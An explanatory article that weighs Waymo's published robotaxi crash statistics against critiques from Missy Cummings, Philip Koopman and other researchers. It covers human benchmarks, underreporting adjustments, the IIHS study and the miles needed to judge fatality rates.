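# Academic critics of Waymo's safety claims: Missy Cummings, Philip Koopman and others

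## What Waymo claims and who disputes it

Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company, Alphabet, runs a driverless taxi service in a growing number of American cities. It publishes its crash record and says its cars have far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers in the same places. Several academics who study road safety and automated vehicles dispute how much that record shows. The best known are Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, and Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University. The argument is mostly about what Waymo's numbers should be compared with and how much a low crash rate would prove.

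Waymo's most recent figures cover the 271.3 million rider-only miles its cars had driven through June 2026. Rider-only means there was no human driver in the car, whether or not it carried a passenger. Waymo reports on its safety page that its cars had 95 percent fewer crashes involving a serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had over that distance, 82 percent fewer with any injury, and 82 percent fewer in which an airbag went off. The company counts crashes regardless of who was at fault. It also reports 93 percent fewer injury crashes with pedestrians, 86 percent fewer with cyclists and 82 percent fewer with motorcyclists.

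These percentages have changed little as Waymo's mileage has grown. At 170 million miles, Waymo reported 92 percent for serious injuries, 83 percent for airbag deployments and 82 percent for any injury. At 220 million miles, Waymo (2026) reported 94, 82 and 82 percent.

Waymo also makes a shorter version of the claim, which Axios quoted in *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* as "more than 10 times safer than the average human driver." This fits the 95 percent reduction in serious-injury crashes, a factor of about 20, but overstates the 82 percent reduction in injury crashes overall, a factor of between five and six. The serious-injury figure is also based on very few events. Waymo puts the reduction at 55 crashes, which implies that its cars had about three where human drivers would have had about 58.

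### How Waymo makes the figure

Each percentage comes from four counts: Waymo's crashes, Waymo's miles, human crashes and human miles. The difficulty is in making the two pairs match.

Waymo counts its own crashes from reports it must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. Since 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required companies to report any automated vehicle crash in which physical contact causes, or allegedly causes, property damage, injury or death. Waymo sorts these reports by outcome. For serious injuries, it requests the police report and counts the crash if the police recorded an incapacitating injury or a death. If the report has not arrived by publication, Waymo marks the case as unknown. It leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car or its car was in a legal parking space, on the grounds that police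 statistics do not count such vehicles either.

NHTSA wrote the order mainly to find defects and enforce recalls. Companies must report their crashes but not their miles, as the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that insurers fund, points out in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*. Waymo publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily, and other companies do not. Waymo's crash rate therefore divides the crashes it is legally required to report by mileage figures it supplies itself. Waymo also publishes a list of the reports it counted and the outcome group it put each one in, so outsiders can redo the calculations. The reporting rules have changed, however. Waymo (2025) notes that a third amendment to the order took effect in June 2025.

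Waymo calculates its human benchmark, the crash rate for human drivers, from state records of police-reported crashes and official estimates of miles driven in the counties where it operates. It includes only passenger vehicles and excludes freeways because its cars have driven few miles on them. Waymo then adjusts the benchmark in two ways.

One adjustment weights the benchmark towards the areas where Waymo's cars drive most, because crash rates are higher in dense parts of a city and a taxi fleet spends a lot of its time there. Waymo added this weighting to its safety page in January 2025 (Waymo, 2025). In the same update, it began reviewing its injury reports by hand and including injuries of unknown severity.

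The safety page does not adjust for the hour of the day, since the official mileage data are annual averages. A separate Waymo study, *Do time of day and day of week matter*, did adjust for it and found that human drivers who matched the fleet's mix of places and times would crash between 1.41 and 1.71 times as often as the general population. Compared with that benchmark, Waymo had 82 percent fewer crashes with any injury, 86 percent fewer with an airbag deployment and 90 percent fewer with serious or fatal injuries, close to the reductions on the safety page.

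The other adjustment is for crashes that are not reported to the police. NHTSA estimates that 32 percent of human injury crashes go unreported. If the police record only 68 in every 100, the recorded number must be increased by about 47 percent to match the true one. Waymo applies this adjustment to the any-injury benchmark but not to the airbag and serious-injury benchmarks, although it thinks that some of those crashes go unreported too.

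After these steps, the any-injury benchmark is 3.77 crashes per million miles. At that rate, average human drivers would have about 1,023 injury crashes over 271.3 million miles. Waymo's rate is 0.67, which gives about 182. The difference is the "841 fewer" injury crashes on the safety page.

In a post of September 24, 2026, Waymo went further, calling the data "unequivocal" and saying that at least 841 people had escaped injury. According to a footnote, this figure assumes at least one injured person per crash. Unlike the 182, which is a count of actual events, the 1,023 is an estimate that depends on every choice described above. Waymo is more careful in its methodology notes, where it concedes that no perfect "apples-to-apples" comparison is possible with today's data.

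The estimate matters more in some cities than in others. The table gives Waymo's any-injury rate per million miles in each of the five areas it counts.

| Area | Rider-only miles (millions) | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% |
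| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% |

Waymo's rate stays between 0.52 and 0.86 everywhere. The benchmark more than triples between Phoenix and San Francisco, which accounts for most of the variation in the last column. San Francisco accounts for 30 percent of the miles but, at these rates, nearly 500 of the 841 crashes, so its benchmark is probably the first thing to check for anyone who doubts the overall figure. Even the smallest reduction in the table, 65 percent in Los Angeles, is large.

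### Counting vehicles or counting crashes

The rates for Waymo and human drivers are both calculated by dividing the number of vehicles in crashes by the miles driven. A two-car crash therefore counts twice, but this doesn't inflate the human figure, as Waymo's own example shows.

If two human drivers each travel 100 miles and then hit each other, they have had one crash in 200 miles, or half a crash per 100 miles. But two vehicles crashed in those 200 miles, so the crashed-vehicle rate is one per 100 miles. If a driverless car travels 100 miles and then collides with a car from outside its fleet, the fleet's records show one crash in 100 miles, because they don't include the other car's miles. Comparing that figure with the humans' half a crash per 100 miles makes the driverless car look twice as dangerous, although it had one crash in 100 miles, just as each human driver did. The crashed-vehicle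 rate is one per 100 miles in both cases.

Counting crashed vehicles instead of crashes gives a much higher rate. In 2022, American police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, over 3.2 trillion miles of driving. That is 1.9 crashes per million miles, but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Official summaries usually give the number of crashes, which makes it easy to compare a company's record with the wrong rate, but Waymo's method is sound on this point.

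### The published research

The safety page follows methods that Waymo's researchers have published in a peer-reviewed journal. They first studied 7.1 million rider-only miles and found an 80 percent lower rate of any-injury crashes, according to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026). The main paper, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon, Chen and colleagues, 2025), covers 56.7 million miles through January 2025. It was the first with enough miles for statistical conclusions about airbag and serious-injury crashes, and Waymo's rates of both were significantly lower than the benchmark.

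Kusano and colleagues also split the crashes into eleven types. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, where Waymo's rate of injury crashes was 96 percent lower than that of human drivers (95 percent confidence interval, 87 to 99). Waymo did not do significantly worse than human drivers in any of the eleven types, but the rarer types had so few crashes that a modest increase could go unnoticed.

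The pattern has held since. Through June 2026, Waymo had 15 intersection crashes with an injury, compared with the 404 predicted by the benchmark. The reduction is much smaller for rear-end crashes with an injury. Waymo had 88, which is 48 percent fewer than the predicted 169. Rear-end crashes now make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, including those in which another driver hit the Waymo.

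*Where ADS Crashes Differ* is a partial check on Waymo's claims that does not rely on mileage data. It compares the mix of crash types across every company that files under the Standing General Order. The results point in the same direction as Waymo's, but they describe driverless cars in general and cannot be used to calculate any company's crash rate.

### The critics and their questions

Cummings flew fighter jets for the US Navy, then researched how people and automated systems work together, and later served as a safety adviser at NHTSA. Koopman is a safety engineer who has spent much of his career on how vehicle software fails, and he was the main author of UL 4600, a standard for arguing that an autonomous product is safe. Henry Liu and Matthew Raifman come from transport research. Liu is an engineering professor at the University of Michigan who has led Mcity, the university's test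 track for automated vehicles, and Raifman is a road safety researcher at the University of California, Berkeley.

Cummings and Koopman were making their case before Waymo had much of a safety record. Brookings' *The evolving safety and policy challenges of self-driving cars* (2024) quotes Koopman's 2023 testimony to Congress: "Computers make mistakes too." In the same piece, Cummings suggests that self-driving cars might only replace the errors of human drivers with "human coding errors." Both were talking about self-driving cars in general and disputing the inference that a computer must be safer because it cannot get drunk or tired. They were plainly right about that, but their argument is weaker against a crash rate, which already includes crashes caused by software errors. If coding errors were replacing human driving errors at close to an equal rate, the effect should be visible in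 Waymo's injury figures.

The Brookings commentary concluded that the safety advantages of self-driving cars were "aspirational but have not been proven." Its main evidence from Waymo was a study of about seven million miles, and the company now has nearly forty times as many. But the commentary also cautioned that the study covered only non-fatal crashes, in the restricted areas and conditions where Waymo drives. More miles of the same kind do not resolve either reservation.

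The dispute is easier to follow if one keeps apart three questions that often get run together.

Whether Waymo's average crash rate is lower than that of human drivers depends on which drivers and streets are used for comparison and how unreported crashes are accounted for. Waymo's own researchers found that it is lower. The IIHS, using Waymo's mileage data, has since found 81 percent fewer injury crashes per mile in four cities.

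Waymo does not claim to have shown that its death rate is lower than that of human drivers. It counts deaths in its "serious injury or worse" category but gives no separate figure for them, because it has not driven enough miles in its operating areas to detect a statistically significant difference. A reduction in serious injuries makes a reduction in deaths likely, but is not a measurement of one.

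A low average crash rate does not establish that the system is acceptably safe. Every car in the fleet runs much the same software, so the fleet could crash far less often than human drivers overall and still mishandle one kind of situation every time it comes up. The average also reflects past performance, because Waymo pools the miles from all its past software and hardware, and most of those miles come from versions other than the next one it will put on the road.

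Waymo agrees that this last question is separate. Waymo says on its safety page that the crash comparison is not meant to establish what level of safety is reasonable, and that the company decides whether a release is "safe enough" before deployment, by other means. The main one is a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Waymo uses the crash record to check afterward whether that argument was right.

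## Are the comparisons with human drivers fair?

Using California figures from 2021 and 2022, Cummings once calculated that Waymo's cars crashed about four times as often as human drivers. Her figures are now mostly of historical interest, but the flaw in them shows how much such comparisons depend on what counts as a crash.

### Cummings's crash rates

Cummings counted every California collision that Waymo had reported under the Standing General Order, however slight the damage and whether or not a safety driver was in the car. For human drivers, she used a national rate of police-reported crashes, which leaves out many minor collisions.

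Waymo's researchers pointed out the mismatch in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2023). The factor of four comes from dividing Waymo's San Francisco rate for contacts of every kind (16.5 per million miles) by the national rate for police-reported crashes (4.10). When the researchers compared only police-reported crashes in San Francisco, Waymo's rate was 1.7 and the human rate was 5.86. Waymo's figure was based on only three crashes, but the objection to Cummings's method is plainly right.

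That didn't settle the question of minor contacts. Kusano and colleagues also estimated how often human drivers in San Francisco have crashes of any severity, including unreported ones, and got 10.5 per million miles. Waymo's rate was 57 percent higher, a difference just short of statistical significance. But a study of ride-hail cars fitted with recording equipment had found 64.9 human crashes per million miles in the same city, which would put Waymo 70 percent lower. Because the human figures were so far apart, the Waymo team called the comparison inconclusive. Many of the contacts are very slight. Waymo says that neither vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mph in 41 percent of its reported collisions through June 2026, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists.

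In a later study, Cummings analyzed crashes from December 2021 to November 2023. The trucking magazine Land Line reported her results in *Self-driving vehicles not ready for prime time, study suggests* (2025). Per million miles, average human drivers had about 2.2 non-fatal crashes, ride-hail drivers nearly 14 and Waymo about 10. Cruise and Zoox, two rival robotaxi companies, had rates as high as 30 and 40. Cummings told the magazine that Waymo was "at best" on par with ride-hail drivers, and so several times more dangerous than the average driver. The magazine cautioned that the differences were not statistically significant.

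Cummings's figure for average drivers looks too low for this comparison. The national rate in the Waymo paper, for passenger vehicles on surface streets, is 4.10 crashed vehicles per million miles. At about 1.8 vehicles per crash, that is 2.3 crashes per million miles, almost exactly her figure. She probably counted crashes instead of crashed vehicles, which would make every other group look nearly twice as dangerous as it was compared with average drivers.

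The comparison with ride-hail drivers is more informative because both sides reported minor crashes on the same city streets. Chen and Shladover (2024), in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, compared Waymo and Cruise with Uber drivers in San Francisco, using crash reports that the companies had to file with California regulators. Uber drivers had 15.5 crashes per million miles and Waymo had 14.1, while Cruise had more than either. Waymo had driven less than a million miles in that sample, and Chen and Shladover drew no conclusion about which was safer. Cummings asked what was going on with ride-hail drivers. The most likely explanation is that they drive in dense traffic and that their companies report minor crashes that other drivers don't.

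Later data of this kind is poor. Uber and Lyft redacted much of what they filed for the following year, and Waymo now says it does not use taxi or ride-hail drivers as a benchmark because public data on their crashes and mileage is lacking.

### The insurance institute's study

The IIHS study *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) addressed the reporting problem by removing the automated-vehicle crashes that a human driver would not have reported, rather than estimating how many human crashes go unreported.

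Three researchers started with 1,692 reports that all companies filed under the Standing General Order between July 2021 and December 2024. Merging duplicates left 977 incidents. Dropping cases that happened off public roads, under manual control or without a real crash left 736. For each one, the researchers read the company's narrative and asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police, ignoring the cost of damaged sensors and the fact that a company owned the car. Two of the three had to agree; otherwise, all three discussed the case. They judged 159 of the crashes reportable or possibly reportable. Of these, 64 involved Waymo cars with no human driver.

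Waymo's cars had driven about 50 million rider-only miles in that time, which gives 1.28 crashes per million miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas, excluding freeways, had 4.06. Waymo's rate was 68 percent lower, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 60 to 75. For injury crashes, Waymo's rate was 0.28 and the human rate was 1.49, a reduction of 81 percent. The Waymo figure comes from 14 crashes and leaves out seven in which nobody knew whether anyone was hurt. If all seven had caused injuries, the reduction would still be about 72 percent.

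This is the best evidence so far from outside the company, and it uses no underreporting adjustment, but it depends on judgment. Teoh and colleagues checked their coding by looking for signs of police involvement in the reports. They found them in 68 percent of the crashes they had called reportable, 42 percent of the "maybe" group and 16 percent of those they had rejected. They took this to suggest that their method was conservative. But 16 percent of the 577 crashes they rejected is about 92. By these percentages, the police were involved in roughly 180 crashes, more than the 159 the researchers counted. If Waymo's count were too low by the same proportion, the 68 percent reduction would shrink to about 64 percent.

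Companies also write the crash narratives, and they leave out details. *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, a study of crash types, used a language model to code narratives from every operator. It labeled 20 of 112 airbag crashes as not worth reporting to the police because the narratives never mentioned the airbag. Teoh and colleagues avoided this error by counting any crash with a recorded airbag deployment, but they couldn't make up for every missing detail this way.

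The results vary by city. Waymo's overall crash rate was 76 percent lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 71 percent lower in Los Angeles, but only 35 percent lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3 percent higher, but that figure means very little because it is based on only two Waymo crashes.

San Francisco deserves more attention because Waymo had 25 crashes there. The human crash rate was 2.40 per million miles, compared with 4.63 in Phoenix, and more than half of the San Francisco crashes involved an injury, compared with 29 percent in Phoenix. The San Francisco records are probably missing minor crashes. Kusano and colleagues had already noticed that California's police records contain unusually few property-damage crashes relative to injury crashes. Missing minor crashes would make human drivers look safer than they are. For injury crashes, which the police record more reliably,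 Waymo's rate in San Francisco was 76 percent lower than the human rate.

### Sudden braking

Cummings also examined the causes of 200-odd crashes involving Waymo, Cruise and Zoox cars. In nearly half, another vehicle hit the robotaxi from behind, about twice the share of rear-end crashes among human drivers. Cummings attributed many of these to "phantom braking," in which a car brakes hard for something that isn't there. Land Line reported that about half of the crashes involved a car detecting a nonexistent object, while only a tenth involved a failure to detect a real one. Nearly a third followed unexpected moves by other drivers, such as opening a car door into traffic. Cummings thought a competent city driver would have anticipated these moves.

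These shares pool three companies, and the federal investigation into sudden braking that the magazine mentioned concerned Zoox. If a car avoids most other kinds of crash, rear-end crashes will make up a large share of its crashes even if drivers hit it from behind no more often than they hit other cars. Teoh and colleagues found that, in two-vehicle crashes, other drivers rear-ended Waymo's cars 0.26 times per million miles, compared with 0.43 for human-driven cars. Waymo's rate was 40 percent lower, although the confidence interval just includes no difference.

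So phantom braking has not made Waymo's cars more likely than others to be hit from behind, but it may still cause some of the remaining rear-end crashes. Waymo's cars were hit in 13 of these crashes and hit another vehicle in only two, so almost all of the remaining problem is how following drivers react to them. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* checked how often automated cars were stationary when hit and found no sign of abrupt braking, but a car hit during a sudden stop might still be moving.

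### Roads, drivers and older cars

Liu, the Michigan engineer, objects that Waymo's cars have mostly driven on city streets with limits of 35 mph or less, while people also use highways and fast arterial roads. "It's not apples to apples," he told the journalist David Zipper in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (2026). Both Waymo and the IIHS remove freeways from the human figures, which addresses much of the objection but not the difference in arterial driving. In the IIHS data, roads with limits above 45 mph account for a fifth of the human crashes and none of Waymo's. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened where the limit was 25 mph or less, compared with 8 percent of the human ones. Nobody has the mileage by speed limit needed to correct for this difference directly.

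Driving on slow streets does not necessarily favor Waymo in a count of all crashes, since many slow streets are in dense areas with high crash rates. Speed affects how badly people are hurt more than it affects the number of crashes, so Liu's point probably applies most to the serious-injury figures.

Another complaint is that the human benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, and people in old cars without modern safety equipment. Waymo accepts this but defends the benchmark because it measures what happens on the roads now. Nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive, so nobody can calculate their crash rate. Teoh and colleagues consider it legitimate to compare Waymo with either average or sober, attentive drivers, but warn that beating the human average does not make a car "safe." A sober, attentive driver would have to crash 82 percent less often than average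 to match Waymo's published injury rate. Excluding drunk drivers alone seems unlikely to lower the benchmark that much. Excluding every lapse of attention as well might come closer, but no real driver is always attentive.

Insurance data indicates that older cars explain very little of the difference between Waymo and human drivers. The insurer Swiss Re and co-authors from Waymo compared liability claims, which are claims for damage or injury that a driver caused. Over 3.8 million rider-only miles, Waymo had 76 percent fewer property-damage claims than human drivers and no bodily-injury claims. A later study covered 25 million miles. According to Waymo's summary, property-damage claims were 88 percent lower and bodily-injury claims 92 percent lower than for human drivers overall. Compared with human drivers of cars from model years 2018 to 2021, they were 86 and 90 percent lower.

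The Swiss Re work is not independent of Waymo. Chen and Shladover noted that the first study relied on estimates of how far insured people drive and combined data from San Francisco and Phoenix. Liability claims also leave out crashes for which Waymo's insurer owes nothing, so they are a better measure of the harm Waymo's cars cause than of how often the cars crash.

### Who holds the data

Liu also cautions that outsiders lack the raw data and depend on what Waymo chooses to share. Waymo disputes this and points to its published files, which list its crashes and give its miles and the human crash counts for small areas of each city. Anyone can use these files to redo the location weighting. NHTSA can also act against a company that files its crash reports badly.

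The mileage is easier to doubt in principle, since even the IIHS had to get it from Waymo. But exaggeration alone is an implausible explanation for the institute's result, because Waymo would have had to overstate its miles more than threefold while also reporting mileage to California regulators. Liu has a stronger case for wanting experiments that control for weather and road conditions. The published files do not separate occupied miles from empty ones or give the hour of each trip.

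They also don't give crash rates for each software release. Koopman argues that companies should "reset the odometer" after a major update. Teoh and colleagues give rates by year, which are a rough substitute. Waymo's reportable crashes fell from 1.75 per million miles in 2023 to 1.18 in 2024, and its injury crashes fell from 0.66 to 0.20. Including older miles evidently didn't make the newer cars look safer over that period. Yearly averages could still hide a bad release that Waymo quickly withdrew, and they can't be used to predict the next one.

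### Empty cars

Koopman has calculated how much lower Waymo's injury figures could be because its cars have no driver to be hurt. About half of Waymo's miles in California are driven without passengers. If the other half carry one passenger each, the average is 0.5 people per car. A human-driven taxi with the same pattern of trips would average 1.5, because the driver is always in the car. In identical crashes, the robotaxi would therefore cause a third as much harm to its occupants, without driving any better.

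The effect shows up in the crash data. Of the 64 Waymo crashes in the IIHS study, 31 involved an empty car, and 25 of those caused only property damage, compared with 18 of the 33 crashes with people on board. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* measures the effect for driverless cars from all companies, most of them Waymo's. Among the more severe crashes, someone was injured in 28 percent of those involving driverless cars and 66 percent of those involving human drivers. Counting only occupied driverless cars raises the 28 percent to 44 percent, which removes about 42 percent of the gap.

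Waymo replies that its injury count includes everyone in the crash, such as pedestrians and people in other cars, and that its airbags fire whether or not anyone is inside. Crashes with an airbag deployment in any vehicle are 82 percent below the benchmark, the same reduction as for injuries. This is a good reply, because an empty seat can't prevent an airbag from going off, so most of the difference must come from fewer or gentler crashes. But the injury figure still makes Waymo look somewhat better than it should, and the airbag data doesn't contradict Koopman's estimate, which covered only occupants.

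Waymos also add traffic when they drive empty. Streetsblog SF's *Report Waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026) cites a finding that they spend nearly 15 percent more time driving empty than Uber and Lyft cars do. Teoh and colleagues warn that extra driving could reduce or reverse the benefit of having fewer people exposed to injury. Waymo answers that it would have to increase total driving by over 80 percent to cause a net increase in crashes, but this calculation is wrong. At its published injury rate, Waymo could drive more than five miles for every human-driven mile it replaced before injury crashes went up. The net effect still depends on how people would otherwise have traveled, because a ride that replaces a walk replaces no driving and only adds crash risk.

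### How much the benchmark matters

Some of these objections can be roughly quantified. Waymo's human benchmark of 3.77 injury crashes per million miles includes the 32 percent underreporting adjustment. Without it, the benchmark falls to about 2.56. Waymo acknowledges that underreporting may vary by place, so the national estimate could be wrong for its cities. The effect of empty cars is harder to remove, but the crash-type study suggests that injury crashes would be about 1.56 times as common if every driverless car in a crash had been occupied. That figure comes from a small sample that includes other companies' cars, so the last two rows below are only rough estimates.

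| Injury crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| As Waymo publishes it | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| No underreporting adjustment | 0.67 | 2.56 | 74% |
| Empty cars treated as occupied | 1.04 | 3.77 | 72% |
| Both changes | 1.04 | 2.56 | 59% |

Removing the underreporting adjustment is too harsh on Waymo, since some of human drivers' injury crashes do go unreported. Removing it matters most in Los Angeles, where Waymo's reduction in injury crashes was already the smallest and would fall from 65 percent to about 49 percent.

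In San Francisco, Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles for its cars, against a human benchmark of 6.71. The IIHS reports 0.31 against 1.27. The human figures differ by a factor of more than five, mostly because of geography. The IIHS averaged over the whole urban area, including suburbs. For San Francisco County alone, Kusano and colleagues had an unadjusted rate of 3.98, three times the IIHS figure. Weighting towards the streets where Waymo drives most, along with changes in the years and area covered, plausibly explains the increase to about 4.56, and the adjustment for underreporting raises the rate to 6.71.

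Waymo's own rate differs too, because the company counts any alleged injury, while the institute counted only crashes it thought a person would report and excluded those with unknown injuries. The institute's data also ran only through the end of 2024 and included about five injury crashes in San Francisco.

Waymo's benchmark is closer to the streets its cars use, while the institute's requires fewer assumptions. The reduction is 90 percent by Waymo's benchmark and 76 percent by the institute's. Waymo's rate is still 47 percent lower when its higher crash rate is compared with the institute's lower human rate, although that comparison is unfair to Waymo because it sets alleged injuries against police-reported ones.

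## Has Waymo driven far enough to judge deaths?

Waymo's cars have been in three known fatal crashes, apparently without causing any of them. Three crashes are too few to show whether Waymo's death rate is higher or lower than that of human drivers. Koopman has argued this for years, and Waymo now agrees that it hasn't driven enough miles to tell. The dispute is mostly about what people can reasonably conclude in the meantime.

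### How many miles it takes

If a driverless fleet were exactly as dangerous as human drivers, who average m miles per death, its chance of driving M miles without a death would be exp(−M/m). That chance falls to 5 percent when M is about three times m, so a fleet that drives that far without a death is, with 95 percent confidence, no more dangerous than human drivers. Koopman's *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress* uses a rough human average of one fatal crash per 100 million miles, which means a fleet would need to drive about 300 million miles without a death.

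The argument goes back to a 2016 study by the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Zipper reports that the study concluded that proving driverless cars safe could take anywhere from hundreds of millions to hundreds of billions of miles. The range is wide because small improvements are much harder to detect than large ones. If human drivers average one death per 100 million miles, a fleet that was 20 percent safer would typically need to drive about seven billion miles to prove it, and one that was 5 percent safer would need more than 100 billion.

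Koopman made his calculation around mid-2024, when Waymo was giving 50,000 paid rides a week. At five to seven miles a ride, he estimated that 300 million miles would take between 16 and 23 years, or "about 20 years." That assumed the deployment rate stayed the same, but he expected the question to stay open for many years even with reasonable growth. His assumptions implied 250,000 to 350,000 miles a week. By June 2026, Waymo was driving more than 4 million miles a week, including empty miles, which he had left out. At that pace, 300 million miles takes less than a year and a half. His forecast was far too long, but Waymo hasn't met his other condition, that there be no deaths.

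Koopman's more recent estimates are larger. He told Zipper that clear comparisons would be possible at around 2 billion miles, and The New Republic's *Waymos Aren't Going to Solve Traffic Deaths* quotes him as saying that Waymo has to go "a billion miles before we know how fatalities turn out." Neither article explains the figures. They make sense if he no longer assumes a perfect record. Over a billion miles, human drivers would have about ten fatal crashes by his rough average, and Waymo could have up to four and still show a lower rate with 95 percent confidence. Over 2 billion miles, it could have up to 12. At 4 million miles a week, Waymo would reach a billion miles around the end of 2029.

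### Two fatal crashes, or half a death

In January 2026, Zipper's article in Bloomberg started an argument about how to count the deaths so far. Waymo had been in two fatal crashes in 127 million rider-only miles, or one per 64 million miles, while Americans drive about 80 million miles per death. Zipper wrote that Waymo therefore had the higher death rate by this measure, which Raifman, the Berkeley researcher, called "the most accurate measure of safety that we have." But Raifman and Koopman both told him that Waymo hadn't driven enough miles for clear conclusions.

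The first of the two crashes happened in San Francisco in January 2025. Miller (2026), in *Are Waymos Really More Dangerous?*, describes a Tesla going 98 mph that hit a line of cars stopped at a red light. The impact killed someone in one of the cars and pushed that car into an empty Waymo. The second crash happened in Tempe, Arizona, that September. According to Waymo, quoted by Boing Boing (2025), a motorcyclist ran into the back of an empty Waymo that was yielding to a pedestrian. Less than a second later, another vehicle hit the motorcyclist and drove off.

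The journalist Kelsey Piper replied in The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers*. She correctly pointed out that Zipper had compared miles per death for human drivers with miles per involvement in a fatal crash for Waymo. A two-car collision that kills one person counts as one death but two involvements. Piper calculated that human drivers go about 56 million miles per involvement, slightly worse than Waymo's 64 million. She also said the comparison was of little use because there were so few crashes.

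Koopman avoids the mismatch by dividing each death equally among the vehicles in the crash. The Tempe crash involved three vehicles and the San Francisco crash seven, so Waymo's share was 0.33 plus 0.14, or 0.47 deaths. That is a rate of one death per 270 million miles. It is fair to compare this with the human rate of one per 80 million miles because the shares for all vehicles on the road add up to the total number of deaths.

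Waymo objects to fractional rates because they give more weight to crashes that involve fewer vehicles. That objection is reasonable, but the weighting works in Waymo's favor here, since one of its two fatal crashes was a seven-car pileup. Waymo also notes that federal crash reports record only the worst injury in a crash, so nobody can calculate fractional injury rates from them. This matters less for deaths, which are few enough to look up one at a time. Koopman's method is better for estimating how many deaths to attribute to a fleet, but whole crashes are easier to work with when testing whether Waymo's rate is lower than the human one.

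### The count since then

A third death occurred in Dallas on August 7, 2026. FOX 4's *Pedestrian struck by 2 vehicles, including Waymo* reported that a vehicle hit a man crossing the street and pushed him into a Waymo coming the other way. According to Alvarez (2026), in *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)*, the empty Waymo began slowing from 24 mph when it detected him about 150 feet away and was going about 5 mph when he struck its left rear side. Police said nobody was at fault. Koopman's method would add half a death because two vehicles were involved, bringing the total to 0.97.

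A fleet expected to have 6.3 fatal crashes would still have two or fewer 5 percent of the time. With two fatal crashes, Waymo would therefore have needed about 353 million miles, or 6.3 times the 56 million that human drivers average per fatal crash, to show that its rate was below the human one. With three, the multiplier is 7.75 and the requirement rises to 434 million miles.

| Period | Rider-only miles (millions) | Fatal crashes | Miles per fatal crash (millions) | Miles needed to show a lower rate than humans (millions) |
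|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through September 2025 | 127 | 2 | 64 | 353 |
| Through June 2026 | 271 | 2 | 136 | 353 |
| Through November 2026 | about 360 | 3 | about 120 | 434 |

The last row assumes 4 million miles a week since June and leaves out earlier miles in Dallas, which Waymo does not yet include in its published total. On these figures, Waymo looks about twice as good as human drivers, but a fleet no better than human drivers would have a record this good about 12 percent of the time. Without another fatal crash, Waymo would reach the required 434 million miles in spring 2027. Each further fatal crash would add nearly 80 million miles to the requirement, or about 20 weeks of driving.

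A single crash could change the result. On November 16, 2026, a crash involving two Waymos in Phoenix left one person with life-threatening injuries, Wong (2026) reported that day in *Crash involving Waymo cars in Phoenix injures 3*. If those injuries proved fatal, the crash would count twice, and the required mileage would rise to nearly 590 million miles.

The figure for human drivers is also uncertain. The 56 million miles is a national average across all kinds of road, while Waymo has driven mostly on city streets. Waymo advises against using national benchmarks. Its benchmark for serious-injury crashes is about four times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix, so a local benchmark for deaths could easily change the threshold.

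Counting only deaths that a Waymo caused would also change the calculation. The total would apparently be zero, and 360 million miles would pass Koopman's original test of 300 million. But the human benchmark would then have to leave out fatal crashes that were no driver's fault, which would raise the required mileage again and might put Waymo just short of it. Koopman opposes counting by blame. His reasons in *Blame-Free Robotaxi Crashes Are Still Crashes* include the years that court cases take, the settlements that leave blame unresolved and the money companies can spend on lawyers. Waymo also counts crashes regardless of fault in its published figures.

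Waymo has not always been as careful in its public claims as in its statistics. Koopman dismissed its early statements about saving lives as "hype," and The New Republic reports that the company has since walked back a claim that it was already reducing deaths. Trent Victor, Waymo's director of safety research, told Zipper that there was "not yet sufficient mileage to make statistical conclusions about fatal crashes alone."

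### Do fewer injuries mean fewer deaths?

When an outcome is too rare to measure, researchers usually study a more common one that is correlated with it. Piper's main argument takes this approach instead of relying on the death count. Waymo has far fewer crashes that injure people, set off airbags or hit pedestrians, and she thinks this gives "more than enough grounds to place our bets" about deaths.

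There are good reasons to agree. Waymo says its cars are designed to avoid speeding and drunk or distracted driving, which are among the main causes of fatal crashes. Its researchers also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with a simulated Waymo. The simulated Waymo avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. However, such simulations can only test Waymo on crashes that humans have had, so they can't show how often its software would cause a death in some new way.

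Waymo's 95 percent reduction in crashes causing serious injury or death is weaker evidence about deaths than it looks. Through June 2026, Waymo had about three such crashes, compared with 58 expected for human drivers. Both of Waymo's fatal crashes up to then meet its criteria for inclusion, so they were presumably two of the three. At Piper's national rate, human drivers would have been in about five fatal crashes over the same distance, compared with Waymo's two. The 95 percent reduction therefore comes almost entirely from nonfatal crashes with serious injuries, of which Waymo had about one, compared with more than 50 expected for human drivers.

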